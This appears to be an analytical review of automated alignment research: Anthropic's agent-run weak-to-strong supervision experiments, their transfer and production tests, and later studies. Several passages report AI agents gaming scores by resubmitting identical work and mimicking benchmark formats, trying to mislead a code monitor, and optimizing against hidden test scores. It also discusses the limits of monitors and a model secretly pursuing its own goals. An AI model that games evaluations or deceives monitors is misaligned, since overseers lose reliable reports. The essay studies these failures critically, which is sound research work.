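The agents' best method scored almost as high on math as on chat preference, and about half as high on coding. A second method worked on math but made the student model worse on coding. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on its own model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Neither of Anthropic's accounts reports a test on another pair of open models, so there is more evidence about new tasks than about new models.

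### Moving two methods to math and coding

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preference and applied them to the other two testbeds. They allowed changes to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the share of examples to keep) but did not allow components to be added or removed. This ruled out the shortcuts the agents had used on these tasks, because counting answers or running programs would have been a new component.

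The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on math, but Anthropic says it made results worse on coding, which implies that its PGR was below zero and the student was less accurate than its teacher.

On coding, the agents' best method scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method. This was a clear lead, but smaller than the one on chat preference, where it had beaten the human baseline by a factor of four.

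For math, Anthropic marks the best human-tuned method on a chart but doesn't state its score. Most baselines scored about 0.2, and both of the agents' methods scored far higher. But the best baseline on math could be higher than 0.2, because one of the five prompts the untrained student, whose answers are much better on math than on coding. If that baseline had scored 0.6, for example, the second method's 0.75 would be only a modest gain.

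Wen and colleagues also don't describe how they adapted the two methods to math and coding, so it is unclear how much redesign this required. In chat preference, the model compares two responses, and several of the agents' methods check whether its judgement stays the same when the order is swapped. In math and coding, the model judges a single solution, so these methods would need a substitute for the swap, such as listing the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders.

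### Why the second method failed on coding

Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers it gives before any training, which are much weaker on coding than on math. They don't name the method, but the EM posterior fits their description because it uses those predictions to decide which of the teacher's labels to correct.

An invented example shows how the same rule can help on one task and hurt on another. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the method replaces the teacher's label with the student's on a quarter of the examples, all ones where the two disagree. If the untrained student is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the teacher's, it is right in about 73% of the disagreements, and the accuracy of the training labels rises from 60% to about 71%. If the student is right only half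 the time, it is right in just 40% of the disagreements, and the accuracy of the labels falls to 55%.

Students often outperform the labels they learn from, so training on slightly worse labels doesn't necessarily push a student below its teacher. But an untrained model's mistakes about code are unlikely to be random. If it tends to favor tidy, well-commented programs, the corrected labels will favor them too, and the student can easily learn that pattern. This could explain a score below zero, although Wen and colleagues don't report an analysis of the errors.

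The best method must depend less on the student's zero-shot answers, or it would have failed on coding too. It may use knowledge in the student's activations that doesn't show in its answers. Wen and colleagues conclude more generally that how well a method transfers depends on which of the model's capabilities it exploits.

### How strict was the test?

The math and coding tests apparently used the same weak teacher and strong student as the search. Wen and colleagues name only one pair of models for all three testbeds. A method that exploited some peculiarity of the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, could therefore pass these tests and still fail with any other student.

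The retuning is another weakness, because Wen and colleagues don't say who chose the new settings, how many they tried or how they compared them. If the choice relied on the scoring server, the settings were partly selected on the test questions. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and a 20-point gap, picking the best of ten equally good attempts could add about 0.1 to PGR. That is too little to explain the 0.94 on math, but it would be a sizeable part of the lead on coding. The researchers had tuned the human baselines too, which makes the comparison fairer but the scores no more realistic, because someone supervising a stronger model would have no correct labels to tune against.

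*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a transfer test without this problem. A research agent called Arbor improved a search harness, the code that directs how a language model looks for information. Arbor used feedback from only one benchmark, BrowseComp. The researchers then froze the code and ran it on two benchmarks that Arbor had not used. Accuracy had risen by 22 percentage points on held-out BrowseComp questions, from 45.3% to 67.7%. It rose by 6 points on one new benchmark and by 8 on the other, though the error margins before and after overlap for the 8-point gain. Much of the improvement did not carry over, so a frozen version of the agents' weak-to-strong methods might also have scored lower than the retuned one.

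Math and coding were also not entirely new tasks, because the researchers had already seen agents exploit shortcuts in them. Fixing the components ruled out the crudest of these shortcuts, but not patterns that any trained classifier can learn, such as the writing style of the language models that produced the better programs. A method that favours labels matching the student's internal representations might strengthen such a pattern. The most-common-answer shortcut is less of a concern here, because the student evaluates each solution without access to the others.

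Wen and colleagues recommend that future searches use several domains and datasets at once and then test the results on new ones. In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, methods that agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalize, which supports searching on several. But in the weak-to-strong experiment, a search on chat preference alone produced two methods that also worked on math.

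### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

In the production trial, Wen and colleagues changed the model, the data and the training system at once. They applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat responses are. Their best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

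They trace the failure to the untrained model's judgments of the response pairs. They had the model name the better response in a single token, "A" or "B". The margin is the difference between the log probabilities of those two answers. Under the logistic function, a margin of 2 gives A a probability of 0.88, while a margin of 0.2 gives it only 0.55.

On the production data, the margins were too weak to correct many labels. For example, a teacher might pick A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. When this teacher picks A, the method overturns the label only if the model gives A a probability below about 0.36. A model that favours B by a margin of 0.2 gives A a probability of 0.45, which the teacher's choice raises to 0.59, so the label stays A. With a more reliable teacher, which picks A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better,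 the model would have to give A a probability below 0.10 to overturn the label.

If the method changes hardly any labels, it is nearly the same as ordinary training on the teacher's labels, so the gain should be near zero. This failure is milder than the one on coding, where the student's predictions seem to have been confident enough to change labels but too often wrong.

A capable model can produce small margins for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Many models lean towards whichever response comes first. Suppose a model favours the first response by 1.0 in one order and by 0.9 after the swap. Averaging the two orders leaves a margin of only 0.05. A model that answers in a single token also can't work through a difficult comparison first. Wen and colleagues don't say what caused the small margins.

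They suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, and that the method has no fundamental limitation. They did not try letting the model reason in writing before it chose, or using continuation log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to give each response to the user's request and so don't require it to state a judgement.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it has not been tested with a second run that used better elicitation. An easier check, which requires no training, would be to count how often the model's preferred response matched the correct label. If the margins were small but usually pointed the right way, rescaling them might be enough to make the method work. If they were right little more often than chance, the method would need a better source of preferences. Wen and colleagues also draw the less favourable lesson that the agents' ideas tend to exploit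 structure in the data and models they were developed on, and can work elsewhere only if that structure is present there too.

The size of the result is also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues don't name the weak teacher or report its accuracy or the ceiling, so readers can't convert the 0.5 points into a PGR. If they are points of accuracy and the gap between the teacher and the ceiling was 2 points, the PGR would be 0.25, slightly above the human baseline on chat preference. With a gap of 20 points, it would be 0.025. A result within the noise could still reflect a small real benefit. The 0.5 points came from the best of several configurations, so a typical one presumably did no better.

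### Was it the agents' best method?

Anthropic's two accounts of this trial disagree about how the method ranked among the agents' ideas. Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as the EM posterior, which scored 0.78 on chat preference. In its shorter account, Anthropic says it tried the "most effective method". The Decoder followed the shorter account. It reported that the "winning method" brought no significant improvement and wrote in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

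What the failure means depends on which method Anthropic tried. If it tried the method that scored 0.97, then a method that had also worked on math and coding failed on a production model, which would be a serious setback for the main result. If it tried the EM posterior, the method that failed had scored 0.19 lower and depends on the untrained model's predictions, and nobody has reported whether the best method works on a production model.

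The technical account is more likely to be right, because it includes the method's name and a reference to its description. The coding results also suggest that the EM posterior and the best method are different. The EM posterior is built on the student's zero-shot predictions, which are weak on coding, so it should have done poorly there, but the best method doubled the human baseline. Both accounts could be true only if a later version of the EM posterior reached 0.97 and did well on coding despite the weak predictions.

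The accounts also differ on the two methods tested on math and coding, which Wen and colleagues call "representative" and Anthropic calls the two highest-performing. If the second method was the EM posterior, "representative" seems more accurate, because the method that combines a probe with an evolution strategy scored higher, at 0.93, unless that was an earlier version of the winner. The EM posterior would also have failed twice for related reasons, on coding and on Claude Sonnet 4, so the production result would have been fairly predictable.

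Wen and colleagues don't explain why they chose the EM posterior for production, but one practical advantage is that it needs only one answer per question, while the 0.93 method, with its 16 students and two orders, needs 32. They note that production use has requirements beyond the score, including efficient use of hardware and compatibility with existing systems.

### What nobody has tested

The table lists the published results and the main gaps. "Qwen pair" means Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat teaching Qwen3-4B-Base, and results are PGR unless marked otherwise.

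| Method | Dataset | Teacher and student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | Chat preference, used for the search | Qwen pair | 0.97 |
| Best method | Math verification | Apparently the Qwen pair | 0.94 |
| Best method | Coding verification | Apparently the Qwen pair | 0.47 |
| Second method | Math verification | Apparently the Qwen pair | 0.75 |
| Second method | Coding verification | Apparently the Qwen pair | Below 0 |
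| EM posterior | Production data on chat helpfulness | Unnamed teacher, Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.5 points, within noise |
| Best method | Any | Claude Sonnet 4 | None, if the technical account is right |
| Any of the agents' methods | Any | Any other open models | None |

The last row shows the largest gap. Researchers could have tried the same methods on many open models between the 4-billion-parameter student and the commercial model, changing only the teacher or the student. Without such a test, it is impossible to tell whether the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 failed because of the model, the data or the training system.

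Earlier work gives good reason to expect results to vary between models. ANCHOR, the method Le and colleagues designed by hand, did far better with a Llama student than with a Qwen student on the same dataset. Testing it on only one model pair would have made it look either very good or nearly useless, depending on the student.

EleutherAI ran experiments with a similar teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, and that pair is an obvious next test for the agents' methods. Plain training on the teacher's labels consistently produced students better than their teacher. Of the modifications EleutherAI tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent further improvement. If the agents' methods also worked with that student, they would succeed where most of those human-designed modifications failed.

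Other researchers have reused the released task for a different purpose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 work on a version of it, then used records of that work to test whether language models can spot reward hacking. Their experiment changed the agents doing the research, but was not meant to show whether the methods from April work with a new teacher or student.

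### Why model size could change the result

A search on small models can discard methods that would work on large ones. Wen and colleagues report that methods using reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed in their experiment because the models were not capable enough.

Reinforcement learning has a threshold of this kind because it strengthens good outputs that the model already sometimes produces. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. About 81% of the problems yield at least one success to learn from if one attempt in ten succeeds, but fewer than 2% do if one in a thousand succeeds. An agent that sees no progress at the lower rate will reasonably move on, and the team won't learn that the idea works on a better model.

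Whether a method works can depend on the student's size. The confidence loss from 2023 helped the largest students on language tasks but not the smaller ones, so an automated search that used only the smaller students would probably have rejected it.

Methods that do well on small models can also stop working on larger ones. A larger student has more capacity to memorize the teacher's errors, so five passes through the data might suit a small student but harm a large one. If the teacher improves as well, fewer of its labels will be wrong, and a rule that discards half the labels will discard more correct ones. Retuning can fix some of these problems, but only if there is a reliable way to compare settings.

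Wen and colleagues point out that an idea found on large models might also fail on small ones if it relies on good zero-shot answers. But in their own results, the EM posterior, which relies on such answers, worked with a student of 4 billion parameters and failed on a much more capable model. Its success depended on whether the way the model was prompted produced useful answers on the dataset, and a more capable model doesn't guarantee that.

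A method that still works on a larger model may not be the best one for that model. Wen and colleagues expect that agents searching directly on large models might find better ideas, but each experiment would cost more. One compromise would be to search on small models and test the leading methods on somewhat larger ones. Chen and colleagues did this for other alignment problems and found that the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The jump from a 4-billion-parameter student to a commercial model is probably much bigger than that.

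## What have later experiments found?

No published repeat of the April search is known, with Claude or any other agent, on the original pair of models or a new one. The PGR of 0.97 therefore still comes from one team of nine agents. Someone may have rerun the search less visibly, for example in a copy of the released code or in a system card (the report a company issues on a new model's abilities and risks). The nearest published work is the reward-hacking study by Li and colleagues, which reused the task but was not meant to measure PGR again.

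Later studies have given agents other problems. The study closest in design is by Chen and colleagues, including Jiaxin Wen, first author of the April report. They asked whether Claude agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model is processing).

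Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, compared with up to two hours in April, so a team could score roughly 150 methods.

### A score measured against perfection

The agents tried to raise the share of the distance to a perfect benchmark result that training closes. For one benchmark, scored from 0 to 1, it is

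closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (1 − untrained model's score)

This score looks like PGR, but 0 means training made no difference and 1 means a perfect result. It doesn't use a teacher or a ceiling.

A model that scores 0.40 before training and 0.70 afterwards has closed half of the distance to 1. If a weak teacher scored 0.60 on the same test and the ceiling were 0.75, the same model would have a PGR of 0.67. The August percentages therefore can't be compared with the 0.97 from April.

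Measuring against a perfect score prevents anyone from inflating the result by training the ceiling model badly. But a score of 1 may be unreachable if some answers in the benchmark's key are wrong.

Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting score, the total is zero, so an agent gains little from a method that works on only one benchmark. The jailbreak benchmarks used harmful requests disguised by an adversarial suffix, a role-play persona or a rewording.

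### Stricter safeguards

The researchers knew from April that agents would look for shortcuts, and they changed the set-up in several ways.

| | April, weak-to-strong supervision | August, ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| What agents submitted | Predictions | A trained model |
| Search score | PGR on one testbed | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
| Test questions during the search | Visible, without labels | Hidden |
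| Data kept out of the search | Two other testbeds, with settings retuned | One secret benchmark for each failure |
| Review before training | None reported | A Claude model read the code |
| Review afterwards | Researchers disqualified hacked entries | A Claude model read every transcript |

The agents' instructions never mentioned the held-out benchmark, and the operating system blocked access to its data. Each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method before training. The system froze this text before any results came in, so the agent couldn't change its rationale to fit the score.

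One Claude Opus 4.8 monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, trained on text from the agent or another frontier model, or used a larger model to generate data. Without the last two rules, an agent could pass its own good behaviour on to the small model, much as the April agents used their own programming skill on the coding task. Another monitor rejected code that didn't match the paper. Any later edit to the code cancelled the approval.

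The researchers also tested whether each method made the model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. With 500 questions and accuracy near 60%, each interval extends about four percentage points either way, so this rule can miss a loss of a few points.

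### Results on held-out tests and larger models

Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect and the ten tests were independent, that would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. This is much firmer evidence of a real improvement than April's chat preference score, which came from the same test set the agents had used throughout.

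Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the best held-out score and applied it to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original. The held-out gains persisted. They also ran Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length, at both sizes. Petri is the cleaner test because the researchers hadn't used it to choose between methods.

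The original models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so a model 4.7 times larger is still small by commercial standards. In a separate trial, teams of 12 agents searched for a week directly on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, working on all ten failures together. They also made progress, but the search score came from Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

Many of the successful methods resemble elicitation. Since the agents couldn't copy a stronger model, 74% of their methods drew on the target model's own outputs. To reduce sycophancy, for instance, agents adjusted the model's internal activations while it answered, which steered it away from agreeing with the user. They then trained the model on those better answers so that it would give them without the adjustment.

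To get less conventional ideas from the agents, Chen and colleagues also added runs that accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. On power seeking, this raised the winning method's novelty rating from 42 to 66 (the human ideas were rated 41), and the new method did much better in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, novelty rose by a similar amount, but the audit result got worse.

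### Cheating under the new rules

The transcript review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Some of the 39 fall under more than one heading:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden step.

Only one of these entries reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the entries became a reported result.

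The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was the same model as the agents it reviewed, and it relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The rate can't be compared with April's because Wen and colleagues didn't report a count.

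### How far ahead of people were the agents?

The 28 human researchers had no chance to revise their proposals, so the comparison already favours the agents. Anthropic's most striking figure makes the difference look larger still, because it uses the average human proposal rather than the best. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human proposal between about 62% and 71%, depending on which run the comparison uses and whether "20%" means percentage points or a relative improvement.

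The scoring rule also put people at a disadvantage. People proposed methods for seven failures, and on three of them no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third scores zero. An agent could see its result on each benchmark and fix the weak one in its next attempt. Some of the human zeros may therefore be due more to the lack of a second attempt than to the quality of the idea.

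The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or 8.6 hours on the four failures where people had a valid score above zero. Each team had five agents, so 6.4 hours could mean up to 32 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that running Claude costs roughly $4 an hour, which would bring the total to about $128. That is less than the study paid a researcher for one hour, but it leaves out the cost of the graphics processors. They acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the people in the study.

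### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

One test in the August study comes closer to the original motivation for weak-to-strong research. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had had some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once and could change only the data, not the training method. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested.

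In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri result, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets.

The 90% obtained by dividing 65 by 72 is not a PGR. The starting point is the early version of Opus 4.8, whereas PGR would use Sonnet 5's own score on the same audit, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The upper figure comes from Anthropic's full training process rather than from repeating Sonnet 5's method with correct labels.

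More importantly, Sonnet 5 received a Petri audit score after each attempt, showing how well the stronger model was behaving, whereas a weak teacher would be the only source of supervision. The experiment therefore shows a weaker model designing good training data with a trusted score to guide it. The two models were also close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

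The same audit guided the search and produced the final figure, so picking the best of more than 50 attempts may have inflated the 65% a little. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more data-efficient than its production alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues instead compare it with published training recipes. Tülu 3 used about 300,000 examples, 125 times as many as the solution, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million, nearly 600 times as many. They caution that Sonnet 5 addressed only ten failures and that they measured only those ten. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

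When the study appeared on August 28, its title said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. In a later version, Chen and colleagues dropped "reliably" from the title, though not from the body of the paper, and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They also made other claims more cautious by writing that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, a qualifier missing in places from the August text, and by calling the human proposals "one-shot" in the abstract. The main figures are the same in both versions.

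### Do gains on a search score carry over?

The August agents' gains carried over to held-out tests, but agents working on ordinary capabilities have had more mixed results. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data to improve a model in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance together. After each of five rounds, they saw the model's results on one set of questions, while a second set stayed hidden until the end. The hidden code questions came from a different benchmark, but those in the other four subjects came from the same benchmark as the visible ones, which is an easier test of generalization.

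The strongest system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, raised held-out accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points across three base models. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open-source system running a DeepSeek model, lost 0.3. These averages use the version of each model with the best search score. Accuracy improved most in medicine and code, and mostly fell in mathematics. The largest gain, from 23.65% to 38.46% in medicine, came partly from teaching a model to end its answer with an option letter.

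Wang and colleagues conclude that search scores and held-out scores rise together. They show this for Codex on Qwen3-4B-Base, which was also the strong student in April. Its held-out gain on code reached 11 points during training. But the version with the best search score, averaged over three training seeds, gained only about 0.3 points across the five subjects and lost 1.2 on code. The search score may therefore show the general direction of progress but not be a good way to choose the final model. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the best search score came before the last round, so more searching often made things worse.

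### When the score misses the point

A held-out test doesn't help much if the score measures the wrong thing. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, describes three examples in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (August 2026), though none involves weak-to-strong supervision. In each, four to six Claude agents shared their findings and competed on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours.

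The first team had to teach a model artificial concepts, such as a fixed link between red, dogs and triangles, without making its other answers less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Arcadia Impact then checked its interviews, in which it had copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy about its current goal. One agent had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions to get a lucky result. Another had stopped using the public score and was optimizing directly against the held-out one.

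The second team had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, then designed harder tests and found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact regards this as its most successful run by far and suspects that the agents did better research because they could no longer raise their score. Three runs on very different tasks are weak evidence for that explanation, since the backdoor task may have suited the agents better.

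The third team had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had "parasitised" the AI safety community, and language models scored the drafts. The same content could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so the agents resubmitted identical drafts and waited for a high score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring weights and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. Arcadia Impact acknowledges that asking for a one-sided argument may have encouraged this by suggesting that honest research wasn't the aim.

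### Would a rerun give the same result?

Arcadia Impact repeated the second and third runs and saw similar behaviour. In the backdoor task, a team with one fewer agent again noticed that the score had reached its maximum, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies. In the blog-post task, the researchers switched from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, changed the number of agents, ran them for longer and didn't intervene. The agents still resubmitted identical work. The original and repeat teams also chose the same main evidence for the post, which was Claude's share of the changes to a widely used AI-testing program.

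Other studies suggest that these habits depend more on the agent than on the particular run. Wang and colleagues measured how much the datasets that agents selected overlapped between two runs, dividing the number chosen in both runs by the number chosen in either. The overlap averaged 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to detect and segment Quran recitation. Across twelve runs, one agent consistently aimed for a general solution even when this lowered its score, while another memorized the examples it was scored on. The memorizing stopped once the instructions disclosed the held-out test.

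A second team of Claude agents might therefore find methods similar to those from April, which would make it less likely that the first team was lucky. But it would probably also find similar shortcuts, so a second high score from the same agent and scoring server would be weak evidence on whether the first was inflated. A different agent, ideally scored on a secret test set, would be a more independent check. The software around the model would also matter. When Wang and colleagues changed only that software, the average held-out gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points, with one run for each version.

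## What does a high score say about supervising stronger models and automating alignment research?

Anthropic hopes the April result will be useful beyond training one small model on chat preferences. Better weak-to-strong methods might help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and agents that can find such methods might also automate other alignment research. The PGR of 0.97, even if accurate, isn't enough on its own to establish either possibility.

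### How a small model differs from a human supervisor

Burns and colleagues named two ways supervising a superhuman model could be harder than their experiments suggest. One is that human errors may be easy for the model to imitate. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. A model trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict those labels, mistakes included. The students in weak-to-strong experiments have not learned to predict their teachers in this way. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, probably learned very little in pretraining about the mistakes of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat.

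The other difference is that the pretraining data of today's students may include similar questions, whereas a superhuman model's can't include human answers to questions that no human can answer. The superhuman model's knowledge would have to be stored less directly, which may make it harder to draw out. The 2023 image experiment avoided this problem, but chat preference experiments probably don't, since many people write online about which answers they found helpful. Both differences could make PGR higher in the laboratory than it would be with a human supervisor.

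An early objection to the 2023 paper was that the largest students hardly needed a teacher. They did about as well with few-shot prompting as with training on weak labels. Few-shot prompting shows a model a few worked examples before the question and leaves its weights unchanged, so much of the recovered gap may have come from knowledge that a prompt could bring out. However, the examples in those prompts had correct labels, which a weak teacher can't guarantee, and prompts with weak labels did worse. Burns and colleagues also found that training with the confidence loss generally beat few-shot prompting.

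A simple prompt doesn't explain the April gains, because the optimized-prompt baseline scored at most 0.23 on chat preference. But the objection also covers knowledge that prompting doesn't elicit, so it still applies to the agents' method that scored 0.93, which relies heavily on the student's own consistency.

### When the most consistent answer is wrong

Training for consistency can work only if the student model already represents the answer in some form and its most consistent answers are the true ones. In their 2025 paper on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues built a task that fails the first condition. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. Their method, which trains a model on its own mutually consistent labels, did no better than guessing because the model had no information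 about this preference.

The second condition can fail on more ordinary data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were factually correct. The statements also differed in political leaning, which was unrelated to their correctness. They tested several methods, including the CCS probe used in the agents' 0.93 method, and most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

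Canavan and colleagues tested two other challenges. In one, nearly all the training examples had the same label, as might happen in a search for malicious code among mostly harmless programs. In the other, they mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining several methods helped only partly.

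The April testbeds avoid at least one difficulty, unbalanced labels. The chat labels are balanced because each pair of responses appears in both orders, and the researchers balanced the coding data themselves. High scores on such data may therefore overstate how well the methods would do on the tasks where people most need them.

A teacher's labels can help a researcher notice that a probe has found the wrong feature. A probe that found political leaning instead of correctness, for example, would match the labels only about half the time. The labels are less useful when the teacher and student share a mistake. Suppose a human supervisor is right 80% of the time, and the student model represents what people believe clearly and consistently. A probe for human belief might match nearly all of the supervisor's labels, while a perfect probe for truth would match only 80%, so checking against the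 labels would favor the wrong probe. This problem combines the weakness of consistency training with the concern about imitating human errors, and experiments with a small model as the teacher are unlikely to reveal it.

### Is drawing out existing knowledge the goal?

Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods are meant to draw out what the student knows. Burns and colleagues already aimed to do this, and Lang and colleagues train the student on its own labels wherever it probably knows the answer. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues from theory that weak-to-strong generalization can't occur without pretraining, because noise would prevent the student from learning anything useful from a weak teacher.

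A test with real human supervisors in the 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues supports this reply. Five people judged which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man and got about 60% right. A model trained on its own labels got 80%, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. The model already had the ability to make a judgment that people make poorly, and the researchers drew it out without any human labels.

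They also trained a reward model on labels generated by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4, then used it to train a chat assistant. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. The pretrained model apparently contained a good deal of information about which responses people prefer, which makes it easier to attribute the later failure of the EM posterior method on the same model to poor elicitation. However, the two experiments may have used different data.

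If the student supplies nearly all the knowledge, though, a high PGR is weak evidence of how well the method uses a weak supervisor. Researchers could check whether it does by removing the teacher's labels. Shuffling the labels instead would give a confusing result, because the 0.93 method uses them to decide which of the probe's two groups means "A is better", and that decision would become random. A student that should have reached 80% could finish at 20%, which is a PGR of −2 if the teacher is at 60% and the ceiling is 80%.

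A better test would tell the method which group is which and replace all the teacher's other labels with the probe's. If PGR stayed near 0.93, the method would have needed only one yes-or-no fact from the teacher. If it fell sharply, the teacher's labels must have contributed more than that. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which the labels do contribute more, because the student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and uses its pretraining for the hard ones.

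The sun poems would provide the opposite test. A weak teacher trained on that preference could pass it on, so a method that learns from its teacher should beat guessing. Wen and colleagues report neither test for the agents' methods. The tests matter because, in their 2025 results on grade-school math, a Llama model trained on its own labels already matched one trained on correct labels. The agents' 0.94 on math therefore doesn't show that the teacher contributed much.

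### Anthropic's case for automating more research

Anthropic says the April result is "certainly not" a sign that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. More broadly, it claims that the main difficulty will shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. Wen and colleagues argue that if volume can make up for research taste, people should concentrate on finding metrics, data and models that agents can work on without overfitting.

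This would still leave out most alignment research, which has no clear score. Anthropic distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as raising PGR, from "fuzzier" ones, such as planning a research project, and suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could help with the fuzzier ones. For example, a weak-to-strong method could train Claude on human reviewers' comparisons of research plans, even if some of those comparisons were wrong. If the trained model judged plans better than the reviewers did, its verdicts could serve as a score that other agents try to raise.

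Anthropic says this approach depends on methods that work across many domains. The model must also be able to tell which plans are good, and judge this more consistently than it judges which plans sound impressive. Canavan and colleagues say a model may not know enough to answer some questions, such as conceptual research questions. A judge trained to be confident and consistent could firmly endorse or reject plans that nobody can yet assess.

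Wen and colleagues warn that if agents come to produce methods that people can't verify, science would become a search for higher scores, with no understanding of why anything works. They suggest also training agents to make their work legible to people. Anthropic calls for evaluations that agents can't tamper with and for people to inspect both the results and the methods.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

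*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that inspection may not be enough. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. The paper argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

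Bowkis and colleagues begin their argument with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory measurement implies about a model's behaviour in real use. They expect AI errors on these tasks to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

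Combining many results is another such task, because studies by copies of the same model may share a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies test for this, and each has a 50% chance of missing it if it is true. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is pursuing its own goals falls to about 0.02%. If there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would find nothing regardless, it falls only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher.

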